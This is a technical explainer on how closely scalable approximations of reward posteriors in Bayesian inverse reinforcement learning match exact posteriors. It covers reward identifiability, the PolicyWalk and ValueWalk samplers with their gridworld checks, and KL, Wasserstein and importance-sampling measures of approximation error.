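# How closely scalable reward posteriors match exact Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

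## Reward posteriors and why they are approximated

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function an expert is pursuing from the expert's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning returns a probability distribution over reward functions, called the reward posterior, rather than a single best guess. Given a prior and a model of the expert, Bayes' rule determines the posterior, but nobody can compute it exactly outside small problems, so practical methods approximate it. The questions are how far the approximation is from the exact posterior and whether the difference would change what a user of the method does.

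Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced the Bayesian version of the problem in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that a typical set of observations holds too little information to single out one reward. Later work found practical uses for the posterior. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) was motivated by intensive-care medicine, where no one can try out a half-trained policy on patients and a cautious system should avoid treatments that look bad under some plausible reward. The spread of the posterior also shows where demonstrations are missing, which helps in choosing what to ask the expert next. Both uses depend on the posterior's width as well as its centre, so a method that gets the average reward roughly right can still fail at them.

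### The model and its posterior

The setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $p(s'|s,a)$ giving the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The return of a course of action is the sum of its rewards, with the reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. The learner knows every part of the process except the reward function and, in some versions, the transition function.

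The optimal Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(\cdot|s,a)}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

Demonstrations are a list of states and the actions the expert took in them, $\mathcal{D} = \{(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_n,a_n)\}$. To learn from them, the model needs an account of how the expert's choices depend on the reward. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality: the expert picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of $\beta$ times its optimal Q-value. The likelihood of the demonstrations is then

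$$p(\mathcal{D}|r) = \prod_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the expert chooses well. At $\beta=0$ the choices are random. At $\beta=2$, an expert facing two actions whose Q-values differ by 1 takes the better one about 88% of the time. Multiplying the terms together is valid only if the choices are independent once the Q-values are fixed. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the expert follows one unchanging policy and does not explore.

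The prior $p(r)$ holds what the learner believes about rewards before seeing any behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known, a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states probably have negligible reward, and a prior with peaks at both extremes for planning problems with a few goal states. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the reward posterior:

$$p(r|\mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}|r)\,p(r)}{p(\mathcal{D})}, \qquad p(\mathcal{D}) = \int p(\mathcal{D}|r)\,p(r)\,dr.$$

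The full likelihood of the demonstrations includes the transition probabilities, but the same factors appear in the numerator and denominator of the posterior and cancel.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ramachandran and Amir illustrate the ambiguity with a four-state problem. The expert's action in state $s_1$ leads back to $s_1$ with probability 0.4 and to $s_2$ or $s_3$ with probability 0.3 each, and the other states eventually lead back to $s_1$. A high reward at any one of $s_1$, $s_2$ or $s_3$ explains this behaviour.

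Some of this uncertainty comes from having too few demonstrations and shrinks with more data. Five demonstrations of five steps each can visit at most 25 of the 64 squares in an eight-by-eight grid. The likelihood contains Q-values only for the visited squares. Those Q-values also depend on rewards further along the route, but if the expert had no reason to approach or avoid a square, the posterior for its reward stays close to the prior.

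Other ambiguity survives any amount of data. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a change to the reward now called potential shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and set

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here the reward may also depend on the next state $s'$, but averaging over $s'$ returns it to the form $r(s,a)$. Along any path the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving a shift that depends only on the starting state. Every optimal Q-value therefore changes from $Q^*(s,a)$ to $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. This multiplies the numerator and each term of the denominator in the Boltzmann formula by the same factor, $e^{-\beta\Phi(s)}$, which cancels, so the expert's action probabilities do not change.

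Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and one other change. This other change moves reward between the possible successors of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. It is not possible when the reward depends only on state and action, as in the model above. The same theorem covers experts who maximise return plus an entropy bonus for varied behaviour, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result for both kinds of expert.

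Adding a constant to every reward is the simplest case. In a task that never ends, a constant $c$ amounts to shaping with the potential $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, so no demonstration can reveal it. Where the expert can end the episode, the constant matters. With $\gamma=0.9$, subtract 2 from every reward in these two tasks:

- Endless: action A pays 1 a step for ever and B pays 0. Their returns go from 10 and 0 to −10 and −20, and A stays ahead by 10.
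- With an exit: staying pays 1 a step for ever, while leaving pays 0 and ends the episode. Their returns go from 10 and 0 to −10 and −2, so leaving becomes the better choice.

The constant is added at each remaining step, and in the second task the choice of action determines how many steps remain. An expert with $\beta=1$ would almost never leave under the original reward, but would leave about 69% of the time under the shifted one, because leaving at once is worth −2 and staying once before leaving is worth −2.8. Demonstrations in such a task therefore carry information about the constant.

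This is why the definition of shaping in Skalse and colleagues requires the potential to be zero at terminal states. In a task with an exit, a reward shift of $c$ cancels out of comparisons between policies only if the step that ends the episode is shifted by $c/(1-\gamma)$. In the example that final shift is −20, so leaving is worth −20 and staying is worth −10, which restores the original gap of 10. If the potential is not zero at the end, shaping is no longer guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) attributes this to the term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$, which depends on the state $s_n$ where an episode of $n$ steps stops and can therefore change which policy is optimal.

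Mistakes of this kind occur in practice. *DERAIL* (2020), a suite of small diagnostic tasks for reward learning, includes a three-state problem in which the agent either moves back and forth until time runs out or ends the episode early. All rewards are +1 in one version and −1 in the other. Many implementations wrongly set the value of terminal states to zero, so a learner whose rewards come out negative everywhere does well on the second version and badly on the first, regardless of what it has learned about the task. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) corrects this by also learning a reward for the state after the end. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), which uses human comparisons instead of demonstrations, extends each finished episode with endless steps of zero reward, which determines the otherwise arbitrary constant.

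If two rewards give the expert the same action probabilities, their likelihoods are equal, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities. Infinite data would narrow the posterior to a family of equivalent rewards, but their relative probabilities would still depend only on the prior. A correct posterior therefore keeps some width however many demonstrations arrive, and an approximation that shrinks to a point leaves out rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well.

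Losing that part may do no harm. Skalse and colleagues show that the ambiguity left by a Boltzmann-rational expert doesn't matter for computing an optimal policy in the same environment, because all the equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies. Uncertainty from scarce data can matter, because the rewards that remain plausible can have different optimal actions.

### Why exact inference stops at small problems

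Evaluating the posterior at a single candidate reward, up to the normalising constant $p(\mathcal{D})$, requires looking up the prior, finding the optimal Q-values for that reward, and computing the likelihood from those Q-values. Only the second step is hard. $Q^*$ appears on both sides of the Bellman equation, and the maximum inside it depends on what the agent would do in every later state, so solving the equation is a complete planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir call this "an expensive operation" and reduce the work by starting each solution from the optimal policy for the previous candidate, since a small change in reward seldom alters that policy much.

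The saving is enough in a small grid with known transitions. In larger environments, planning means training a neural network by reinforcement learning. Chan and van der Schaar point out that one such training run easily takes hours and inference would need thousands. Even in their own medical and control tasks, where training took minutes, they judged thousands of consecutive runs impractical and left the earlier Bayesian methods out of their comparison.

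The normalising constant is even harder to compute, because it is an integral over every possible reward function. A crude grid of ten values for each of 64 states contains $10^{64}$ reward functions, and each requires solving a separate planning problem. Markov chain Monte Carlo samples the posterior by a random walk that needs only ratios of posterior densities, so it avoids computing the constant. However, the original version for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning still has to plan at each step of the walk.

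Turning the calculation round removes the planning. Given a full set of optimal Q-values, rearranging the Bellman equation yields the reward in one pass:

$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) built the sampler ValueWalk on this step. It proposes Q-values and computes the reward they imply, so it can evaluate the prior and likelihood without solving a planning problem. This does not reduce the number of unknowns, however. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) still described this kind of sampling as computationally intensive and hard to extend to high-dimensional problems, and used an approximation instead.

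There are four main kinds of approximation. Variational inference chooses a convenient family of distributions, often Gaussians, and optimises its parameters to bring it close to the posterior; AVRIL (Chan and van der Schaar) and QVIRL (Bajgar and colleagues, 2026) both work this way. Ensemble methods train several learners that each produce a single estimate, and treat their disagreement as the uncertainty. A Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the most probable reward, with a width set by how sharply the posterior falls away around that peak. Kernel density estimation solves the planning problem for a limited set of sample rewards and smooths the resulting pairs of rewards and demonstrations into a joint density.

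### Approximation error and model error

A reported posterior can mislead because of approximation error or model error. Approximation error is the difference between the reported distribution and the exact posterior for the stated prior, $\beta$ and model of the expert. Model error comes from a prior that rules out the true reward, a wrong $\beta$, or an expert who does not choose as the formula assumes. Better computation reduces approximation error but not model error. This report covers approximation error.

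Model error is common. Skalse and colleagues observe that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or perfectly Boltzmann-rational, so the learning algorithms' assumptions about their data are often wrong. In the ValueWalk paper, Bajgar and colleagues list alternatives, including experts who are rational apart from occasional lapses and experts with systematic irrationalities. Each gives a different likelihood and hence a different exact posterior. Even with the right formula, $\beta$ is easy to get wrong. The likelihood depends only on the product $\beta Q^*$, and doubling every reward doubles every Q-value. If the assumed $\beta$ is twice the true value, rewards half the true size therefore fit the demonstrations just as well, and only the prior can counteract the error.

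Comparing a method's output with the true reward mixes approximation error with error from a mismatched model of the expert. In Ramachandran and Amir's main experiments, one simulated expert had learned by trial and error and stopped short of the best policy, and another looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. Neither chose actions by the Boltzmann formula, so the distance between the inferred and true rewards includes the mismatch as well as any sampling error. The two errors can even offset each other. If the assumed $\beta$ is too high, the exact posterior gives each choice too much weight as evidence and tends to be overconfident. A poor approximation that adds spread may then cover the true reward more often than the exact posterior does. Measuring approximation error alone requires comparing the method's output with a distribution that is known to be accurate and is built on the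 same model and demonstrations.

The final value of the standard variational objective does not show how far the fitted distribution is from the posterior. The objective equals $\log p(\mathcal{D})$ minus the KL divergence from the fitted distribution to the posterior, and nobody can compute the integral $p(\mathcal{D})$. Chan and van der Schaar acknowledged this gap in their conclusion, writing that AVRIL "still represents an approximation" and leaving more exact methods, or guarantees on the maximum divergence, to later work. The case for QVIRL five years later rests on experiments, including a direct comparison with ValueWalk's samples in problems small enough to sample.

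## Computing a reference posterior in a small decision problem

A reference posterior is a set of reward functions that a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampler draws in a problem small enough for the sampler to converge. It is the ground truth for measuring approximation error. PolicyWalk, the original sampler from 2007, moves through the space of reward functions, while ValueWalk moves through the space of Q-values.

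### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir lay a grid over the space of reward functions, with one axis for each state and a fixed spacing $\delta$ between points. PolicyWalk starts at a random point, finds the optimal policy there, and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a neighbouring grid point at random as the candidate reward.
2. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the candidate. For a fixed policy $\pi$ the state values are linear in the reward, $V^\pi = (I-\gamma T^\pi)^{-1} r$, where the matrix $T^\pi$ holds the transition probabilities under $\pi$, so this step is cheap.
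3. Check whether some state now has an action with a higher Q-value than the one the policy takes. If so, the policy is no longer optimal. Update it by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to better actions, starting from the old policy.
4. Divide the prior times the likelihood at the candidate by the same product at the current reward. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to the candidate. Otherwise move with probability equal to the ratio, or stay put.

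The last step makes the walk sample from the posterior. Suppose reward A is twice as probable as its neighbour B. The walk accepts every proposed move from B to A but only half of those from A to B, so moves in the two directions are equally frequent when the walk spends twice as long at A as at B. This condition is called detailed balance.

The planning in step 3 has limited researchers to low-dimensional problems, often with rewards built from a few hand-crafted features, as *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) notes.

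Detailed balance guarantees convergence to the posterior only in the long run. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that, with $N$ states, a uniform prior and rewards no larger than a constant divided by $N$, the walk comes within $\varepsilon$ of the posterior in a number of steps proportional to $N^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With $\beta$ fixed, rewards that small keep the likelihood in the proof within a constant factor of flat, so the demonstrations can move the posterior only a limited way from the prior. Ramachandran and Amir point out that rescaling the rewards afterwards does not change the optimal policy, but getting the same posterior over smaller rewards requires a proportionally larger $\beta$, which appears in an exponent in the bound. The proof also treats the denominator of the Boltzmann formula as a constant, although it changes with the reward. Convergence therefore has to be checked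 case by case for the posteriors that people want to sample.

### ValueWalk

ValueWalk proposes a complete vector of optimal Q-values, $Q$, with one entry for each state and action. The largest entry in each state gives the optimal action. Let $P$ be the matrix whose entries are the probabilities of passing from one state-action pair to the next when the agent follows those optimal actions. The inverse Bellman equation is then a matrix multiplication, $r = (I-\gamma P)Q$, and the sampler can evaluate

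$$p(Q|\mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; p_R\big((I-\gamma P)Q\big)\;\det(I-\gamma P)\prod_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}},$$

where $p_R$ is the prior over rewards. The first factor scores the implied rewards under the prior and the product is the usual likelihood.

The sampler needs the determinant because the prior is a density over rewards, while the walk moves through Q-values. The determinant measures how much the conversion from Q-values to rewards stretches or shrinks each region. Take two states with one reward each. In the first, the agent can stay or move on to the second, where the episode ends. If staying is optimal, the first reward is $(1-\gamma)$ times the state's value, and the determinant is $1-\gamma$, or 0.1 at $\gamma=0.9$. If moving on is optimal, the determinant is 1. A sampler without the determinant would therefore give rewards that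 favour staying ten times too much weight relative to rewards that favour moving on. Within each group the determinant is constant, so omitting it doesn't change the relative weights. As Bajgar and colleagues point out, the determinant needs recomputing only when the optimal policy changes.

When the reward depends only on the state, the sampler walks through state values instead. Otherwise it would have more unknowns than rewards, and most proposals would imply different rewards for actions in the same state.

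ValueWalk proposes samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current point as a particle and gives it a random push across a landscape where probable regions are valleys. The slope of the log posterior steers the particle, so it can travel far and still reach a plausible point, whereas a small random step yields a sample almost identical to the last one. An accept-or-reject step at the end corrects for numerical error along the path. ValueWalk uses a version called the no-U-turn sampler, which stops the path when it begins to double back. The method needs a density whose gradient takes little computation, which ValueWalk obtains by removing the planner.

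Bajgar and colleagues prove that if the walk over Q-values satisfies detailed balance, so does the accompanying walk over rewards. The samples then approach the reward posterior if the chain is ergodic, meaning it can reach every region of positive probability from any starting point. The theorem does not establish how long this convergence takes.

### The nine-state test

To check the sampler, Bajgar and colleagues ran it on a three-by-three gridworld. The agent starts in the top left corner. The top right corner is the goal, which is worth 10 and ends the episode. The middle square of the top row is a hazard worth −30. The learner sees 50 steps of demonstrations and has an independent normal prior on each square's reward, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10.

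ValueWalk and PolicyWalk-HMC each collected 1,000 samples after 100 warm-up steps that tuned the step size. PolicyWalk-HMC is a version of PolicyWalk that keeps the planner but uses Hamiltonian proposals. For both methods, the convergence statistic $\hat{R}$ was at most 1.01 on every reward. $\hat{R}$ compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and a value near 1 means the chains cover the same region. The original PolicyWalk, whose successive samples are far more alike, ran for a million samples, and the paper reports no $\hat{R}$ for it.

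Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests found no significant difference between the PolicyWalk and ValueWalk samples, with all nine p-values above 0.2. The test measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions and gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that big. A high p-value limits how different the two distributions can be, though it doesn't prove that they are equal. If each set of samples was worth 1,000 independent draws, a p-value above 0.2 means that the two cumulative curves never differed by more than about 0.05.

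The samplers' agreement is good evidence that both are correct, because their methods have little in common. PolicyWalk calls a planner and needs no determinant, while ValueWalk inverts the Bellman equation and does no planning. A mistake in either method would probably have made their results differ.

### Sampling costs

Bajgar and colleagues also timed the samplers on larger versions of the grid. Successive MCMC samples are correlated, so the fair unit for comparison is the effective sample, which is the amount of correlated output as informative as one independent draw.

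| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk-HMC | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

At 144 states, PolicyWalk would take about 68 hours to draw 1,000 effective samples, PolicyWalk-HMC about five hours, and ValueWalk about 13 minutes. Hamiltonian proposals therefore reduce the time 13-fold, and removing the planner reduces it a further 24-fold. On nine states, Hamiltonian proposals made almost no difference. ValueWalk's time barely rose between 36 and 144 states, but two grid sizes are too few to support a scaling law.

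Comparisons with a reference posterior use small gridworlds because of these computational demands. ValueWalk also runs on continuous control tasks, where it took between 2 and 19 hours on a graphics processor, but its output there is no longer a reference in the same sense. It samples the weights of a small neural network (a single hidden layer of eight units for the pole-balancing task), so it covers only the Q-functions that network can represent. It evaluates the prior only at selected points and without the determinant. In the published experiments, it also replaces the average over next states with the single next state observed in the data.

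### The shape of the posterior

In the nine-state grid, the posterior tends to concentrate near the true rewards, except at the goal. But it is far from Gaussian. The distribution of the hazard's reward is strongly skewed, and plots of pairs of rewards show sharp edges and strong correlations.

The skew and the edges both come from how the likelihood of a choice varies with the reward. Suppose the expert took a detour ten times instead of the short route through the hazard, that $\beta=3$, and that each unit of hazard reward changes the gap between the two Q-values by one unit. Let $t$ be the hazard reward at which the routes would be equally good. The likelihood of ten detours is about 0.001 if the hazard's reward is $t$, 0.61 if it is one unit lower, and 0.98 if it is two units lower. Below that the likelihood is almost flat, because an expert who already avoids a square behaves the same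 way if the square is even worse. The posterior therefore drops steeply as the hazard reward rises toward $t$, while the prior determines the shape of the lower tail.

The threshold $t$ depends on the rewards along the detour. If those squares are worse, the hazard must also be worse for the detour to make sense. In a plot of the hazard's reward against a detour square's reward, the threshold is therefore a slanted line. Bajgar and colleagues found an edge of this kind, with almost all of the posterior probability on one side of a limit on the ratio of two rewards. Almost all of it also lay on rewards that made the hazard worse than both squares below it.

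The posterior for the goal's reward covers both positive and mildly negative values. An expert may head for the exit because its reward is positive or, as in the earlier example of a task with an exit, because staying would reduce the total reward more than leaving. The pairwise plots confirm that the goal's reward can be negative only when other rewards are negative too, which can't be seen from the separate distribution for each square.

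Bajgar and colleagues found a similar skew in the QVIRL paper when they sampled the posterior for a second three-by-three problem, with a goal worth 100, a 10% chance of slipping, and a prior standard deviation of 66. Many of the nine reward distributions leaned towards negative values, although the distributions of the state values were closer to normal. An approximation that assumes independent normal rewards cannot reproduce such a posterior. AVRIL, which assumes normal rewards, also produced a posterior that was much too narrow on the first grid.

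### How exact the samples are

ValueWalk's guarantee of sampling "from the true posterior" applies to the algorithm as written above. The version that ran differs from it in one way, and sometimes two.

First, it replaces the maximum in the inverse Bellman equation with a softmax, a weighted average that favours the best action, because the softmax is smooth and has a usable gradient. The average is always below the maximum, so the implied rewards are too high. The shortfall is at most $0.28/\bar\alpha$ with two actions and $0.72/\bar\alpha$ with five, where $\bar\alpha$ is a sharpness parameter. At $\bar\alpha=1$ this is negligible beside a prior standard deviation of 10, but at $\bar\alpha=0.1$ it could reach 7. The softmax also makes the determinant formula inexact, because the formula treats the weights in $P$ as fixed when they now change with the Q-values.

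Second, the determinant is optional. Bajgar and colleagues report that leaving it out made no significant difference to the samples in practice. This is expected when most plausible rewards share an optimal policy, since the factor then cancels. The same result is less certain in an eight-by-eight grid with 25 steps of demonstrations, because the best action in many squares remains uncertain and the determinant can vary tenfold between policies, as the two-state example shows.

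The match with PolicyWalk limits how large these errors can be in the nine-state grid, because PolicyWalk uses neither shortcut. But the ValueWalk paper used its larger grids only to measure speed, and the match covers only the distribution of each reward separately. Two pairs of rewards can have the same individual distributions but opposite correlations. If two rewards each have standard deviation 1, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.45 when their correlation is 0.9 and 1.95 when it is −0.9. Policies depend on sums and differences of rewards along a route, and the rewards in this posterior are strongly correlated, so comparing the joint distributions would have been more informative.

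Ramachandran and Amir describe reward posteriors as "typically multimodal", with several separate peaks. If all the chains settle on the same peak, their samples will be similar and $\hat{R}$ will be close to 1, however much probability lies elsewhere. Starting the chains far apart reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A second sampler that moves differently also helps, and a million PolicyWalk steps through nine dimensions is a reasonable search for missing peaks. A comparable search at 144 states would take too much computation.

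On simulated problems, a sampler can be checked without comparing it to a second one. If the true rewards are drawn from the prior and the expert follows the model, 90% credible intervals from an exact posterior contain the true rewards 90% of the time on average. In the QVIRL paper's test on 100 gridworlds, ValueWalk's 90% intervals contained them 88.8% of the time, with a standard error of 0.4 points. The small shortfall may not come from the sampler, because Bajgar and colleagues had turned the highest-reward squares into terminal states, which their prior does not account for.

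Run length also matters, and the runs used in practice are often much shorter than a reference requires. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose method chooses new demonstrations for the expert to give, used 100 warm-up steps and 200 samples, generally thinned to 50 to reduce the correlation between them. Fifty samples are enough for a rough mean, but an estimate of the worst 10% of cases would rest on only five of them.

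### Summing over a grid of rewards

With very few unknown rewards, no sampler is necessary. Choose a finite list of reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_m$, solve the planning problem for each, and divide by the total:

$$p(r_i|\mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}|r_i)\,p(r_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} p(\mathcal{D}|r_j)\,p(r_j)}.$$

Enumeration evaluates every reward function on the list, so it can't miss a peak there, and it doesn't depend on a Markov chain converging. The answer is exact, apart from rounding, for a prior confined to the list. For a continuous prior it is an approximation, but the error is easy to test by halving the spacing and checking whether the result changes.

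*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) uses the method for inference itself, not as a reference. It infers how much a human driver dislikes different kinds of terrain. It scores a fixed set of weight vectors and normalises by summation, partly because a small number of candidates performed well enough. Its posterior can assign probability to water being ten times worse than grass only if the set includes weights in that ratio.

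Two published gridworlds are small enough to check the samplers against a posterior computed by summing over a grid of reward values. The one in the QVIRL paper has a single square of unknown reward, with a normal prior of mean −1 and standard deviation 10. Bajgar and colleagues gave the other squares very tight priors, and if their rewards are fixed at the known values, a grid from −41 to 39 in steps of 0.1 requires solving only 801 planning problems. The one in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) has three unknown rewards, for mud, water and lava, each with a uniform prior between −100 and 0. Steps of 1 give about a million combinations, which would take 17 minutes to compute at a millisecond each. Because PolicyWalk also moves on a grid, a sum over the same points would give the exact distribution it is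 supposed to reach, including the correlations and any separate peaks.

The nine-state grid is already too large for this method. Trying ten reward values per square would mean solving a billion planning problems, which would take nearly 12 days at the same speed. Ten values spread evenly between −30 and 30 would also be almost 7 units apart, but in the detour example the likelihood rises from a thousandth to nearly 1 within 2 units. Capturing that rise would take many more values per square.

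Ramachandran and Amir tried a third method in a 16-state problem. They generated rewards, simulated the expert under each, and kept those that reproduced the observed trajectory. The rewards they kept are independent draws, so this method also has no chain that can get stuck. When they plotted the rewards of two arbitrary states, the samples looked much like PolicyWalk's, though they compared them only by eye. The method discards more of the generated rewards as demonstrations lengthen, because a simulated expert who chooses actions Boltzmann-randomly will seldom repeat 50 steps exactly, even under the true reward.

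## Measuring the distance between two reward posteriors

Suppose several thousand MCMC samples represent the reference posterior $p$, and a faster method produced an approximation $q$ from the same demonstrations. Researchers measure the gap between $p$ and $q$ in several ways, and which of two approximations is better can depend on the measure. Some measures compare the distributions directly, some score $q$ against the reward that generated the demonstrations, and some compare the behaviour that follows from $p$ and $q$.

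### KL divergence and Wasserstein distance

The KL divergence from $q$ to $p$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \int q(r)\,\log\frac{q(r)}{p(r)}\,dr.$$

$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ averages the log ratio of the two densities over rewards drawn from $q$, while $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ averages over rewards drawn from the exact posterior $p$. The two can differ greatly. Suppose $p$ has two equal peaks, normal distributions with standard deviation 1 centred at −5 and 5, and $q$ covers only the peak at 5. Then $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is 0.69, because draws from $q$ almost never land on the missing peak. $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is about 24, because half the draws from $p$ land where $q$ has almost no density. Either direction can also be infinite. If the prior confines a reward to values between −100 and 0, the exact posterior gives positive values no probability, so $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is infinite for every Gaussian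 $q$.

Variational methods usually minimise $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$, but reference samples are better suited to $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$. Averaging $\log q$ over the samples gives the part that depends on $q$. The rest depends only on $p$ and contains the unknown normalising constant, so the samples can rank two approximations without giving the divergence of either. Getting a number requires fitting a density to the samples. With a Gaussian fit the answer has a closed form, which for one reward is

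$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \ln\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma_q} + \frac{\sigma_q^2+(\mu_q-\mu_p)^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \frac12.$$

The fit discards any skew, sharp edges or separate peaks, and the nine-state grid's posterior had both skew and edges.

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a single reward, it can be estimated without a density estimate by sorting two equally large sets of samples and averaging the gaps between values of the same rank. Sampling noise is small in this case, since two sets of 5,000 independent draws from the same standard normal differ by about 0.03. For 64 rewards jointly, sampling noise dominates the estimate, because the nearest of 5,000 draws from a 64-dimensional standard normal typically lies about 8 units from a fresh draw. The measured distance is therefore large even between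 two sets of samples from the same distribution.

### Three errors compared

Let the exact posterior for one reward be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written $N(0,1)$, and consider three wrong answers.

| Approximation | KL(q‖p) | KL(p‖q) | Wasserstein-1 | Exact mass in its 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation halved | 0.318 | 0.807 | 0.40 | 59% |
| Mean shifted by 0.8 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.80 | 79% |
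| Standard deviation doubled | 0.807 | 0.318 | 0.80 | 99.9% |

Halving the exact posterior's spread and shifting its mean from 0 to 0.8 give the same $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$, but they can affect decisions differently. Suppose the user must choose between this uncertain reward and a certain reward of 0.5. The exact posterior has mean 0, so the certain reward is better. The halved posterior leads to the same choice, because an error in spread alone cannot change a choice based on expected reward. The shifted posterior leads the user to choose the uncertain reward, which loses 0.5 in expected reward.

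A choice based on CVaR, the average over the worst 10% of cases, depends on the spread. The CVaR is −1.75 under the exact posterior and −0.88 under the one with half the spread. If the certain alternative is worth −1.2, the narrower posterior leads to the wrong choice.

The Wasserstein distance is different for the halved and shifted posteriors but the same for the shifted and doubled ones. It also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the distance by 10 but leaves the KL divergence unchanged, so a Wasserstein distance means little without the posterior's standard deviation.

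### Small KL and wrong moments

For two normal distributions of equal width, a small KL divergence guarantees a small error in the mean. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019), in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, proved that this can fail for other shapes. They constructed pairs of single-peaked distributions with $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ below 0.9 whose means differ by arbitrarily many standard deviations of $p$. They also compared a standard normal $q$ with a t-distribution $p$. As the tails of $p$ get heavier, the ratio of its variance to that of $q$ grows without limit, but the divergence stays below 0.12. The tails lie far enough out to inflate the variance of $p$, but they barely affect the divergence because they hold little probability and draws from $q$ rarely reach them.

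These extreme cases require heavy tails, which a Gaussian prior on rewards rules out. The Boltzmann likelihood never exceeds 1, so the posterior's tails fall at least as fast as the prior's. Large errors are still possible. In the two-peak example, the divergence is 0.69 and the mean is off by 5, about one standard deviation of the exact posterior.

The Wasserstein distance does control these errors. Huggins and colleagues show that if it is at most $\varepsilon$, the means differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and the mean absolute deviations by at most $2\varepsilon$. Bounding the error in the standard deviation requires the Wasserstein-2 distance, which averages squared distances and takes the square root. They also bound that distance using quantities that variational inference can estimate without reference samples, but this bound can be very loose. In a standard test problem about the effect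 of coaching in eight schools, the bound was 15, while the actual error in the mean was 0.14 and the posterior's overall scale was 9.7.

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, propose a different check that needs no reference samples. Because the variational objective cannot show how close $q$ is to $p$, their method draws rewards from $q$ and computes for each the ratio

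$$\frac{p(\mathcal{D}|r)\,p(r)}{q(r)}.$$

Pareto-smoothed importance sampling fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest importance ratios and reports the shape parameter $\hat k$, which measures how heavy their tail is. Yao and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as good, values from 0.5 to 0.7 as usable and higher values as a warning. For reward posteriors, computing the likelihood in the ratio usually requires planning for every draw, unless the method supplies the Q-values itself.

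In the example above, the theoretical value of $k$ is 0.75 for the halved posterior and 0 for the shifted one. The check therefore rejects the halved posterior, which leaves expected reward intact, and passes the shifted one, which changes the choice. This happens because $\hat k$ measures how well reweighting the draws by their ratios would work. Reweighting can easily correct the shifted posterior, but its uncorrected mean is still off by 0.8. Huggins and colleagues found the same gap in experiments and concluded that $\hat k$ is a guide to reweighting, not to the accuracy of $q$ itself.

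### Scoring against the true reward

In a simulated problem the true reward is known, so a simple score for $q$ is the log density it assigns to that reward. The score from a single problem is weak evidence, because the halved posterior gives the true reward a higher density than the exact posterior whenever the truth lies within 0.68 of the centre, which happens half the time. The other half of the time it scores lower, sometimes by a lot. If the true reward is 2, the log density is −8.2 under the halved posterior and −2.9 under the exact one.

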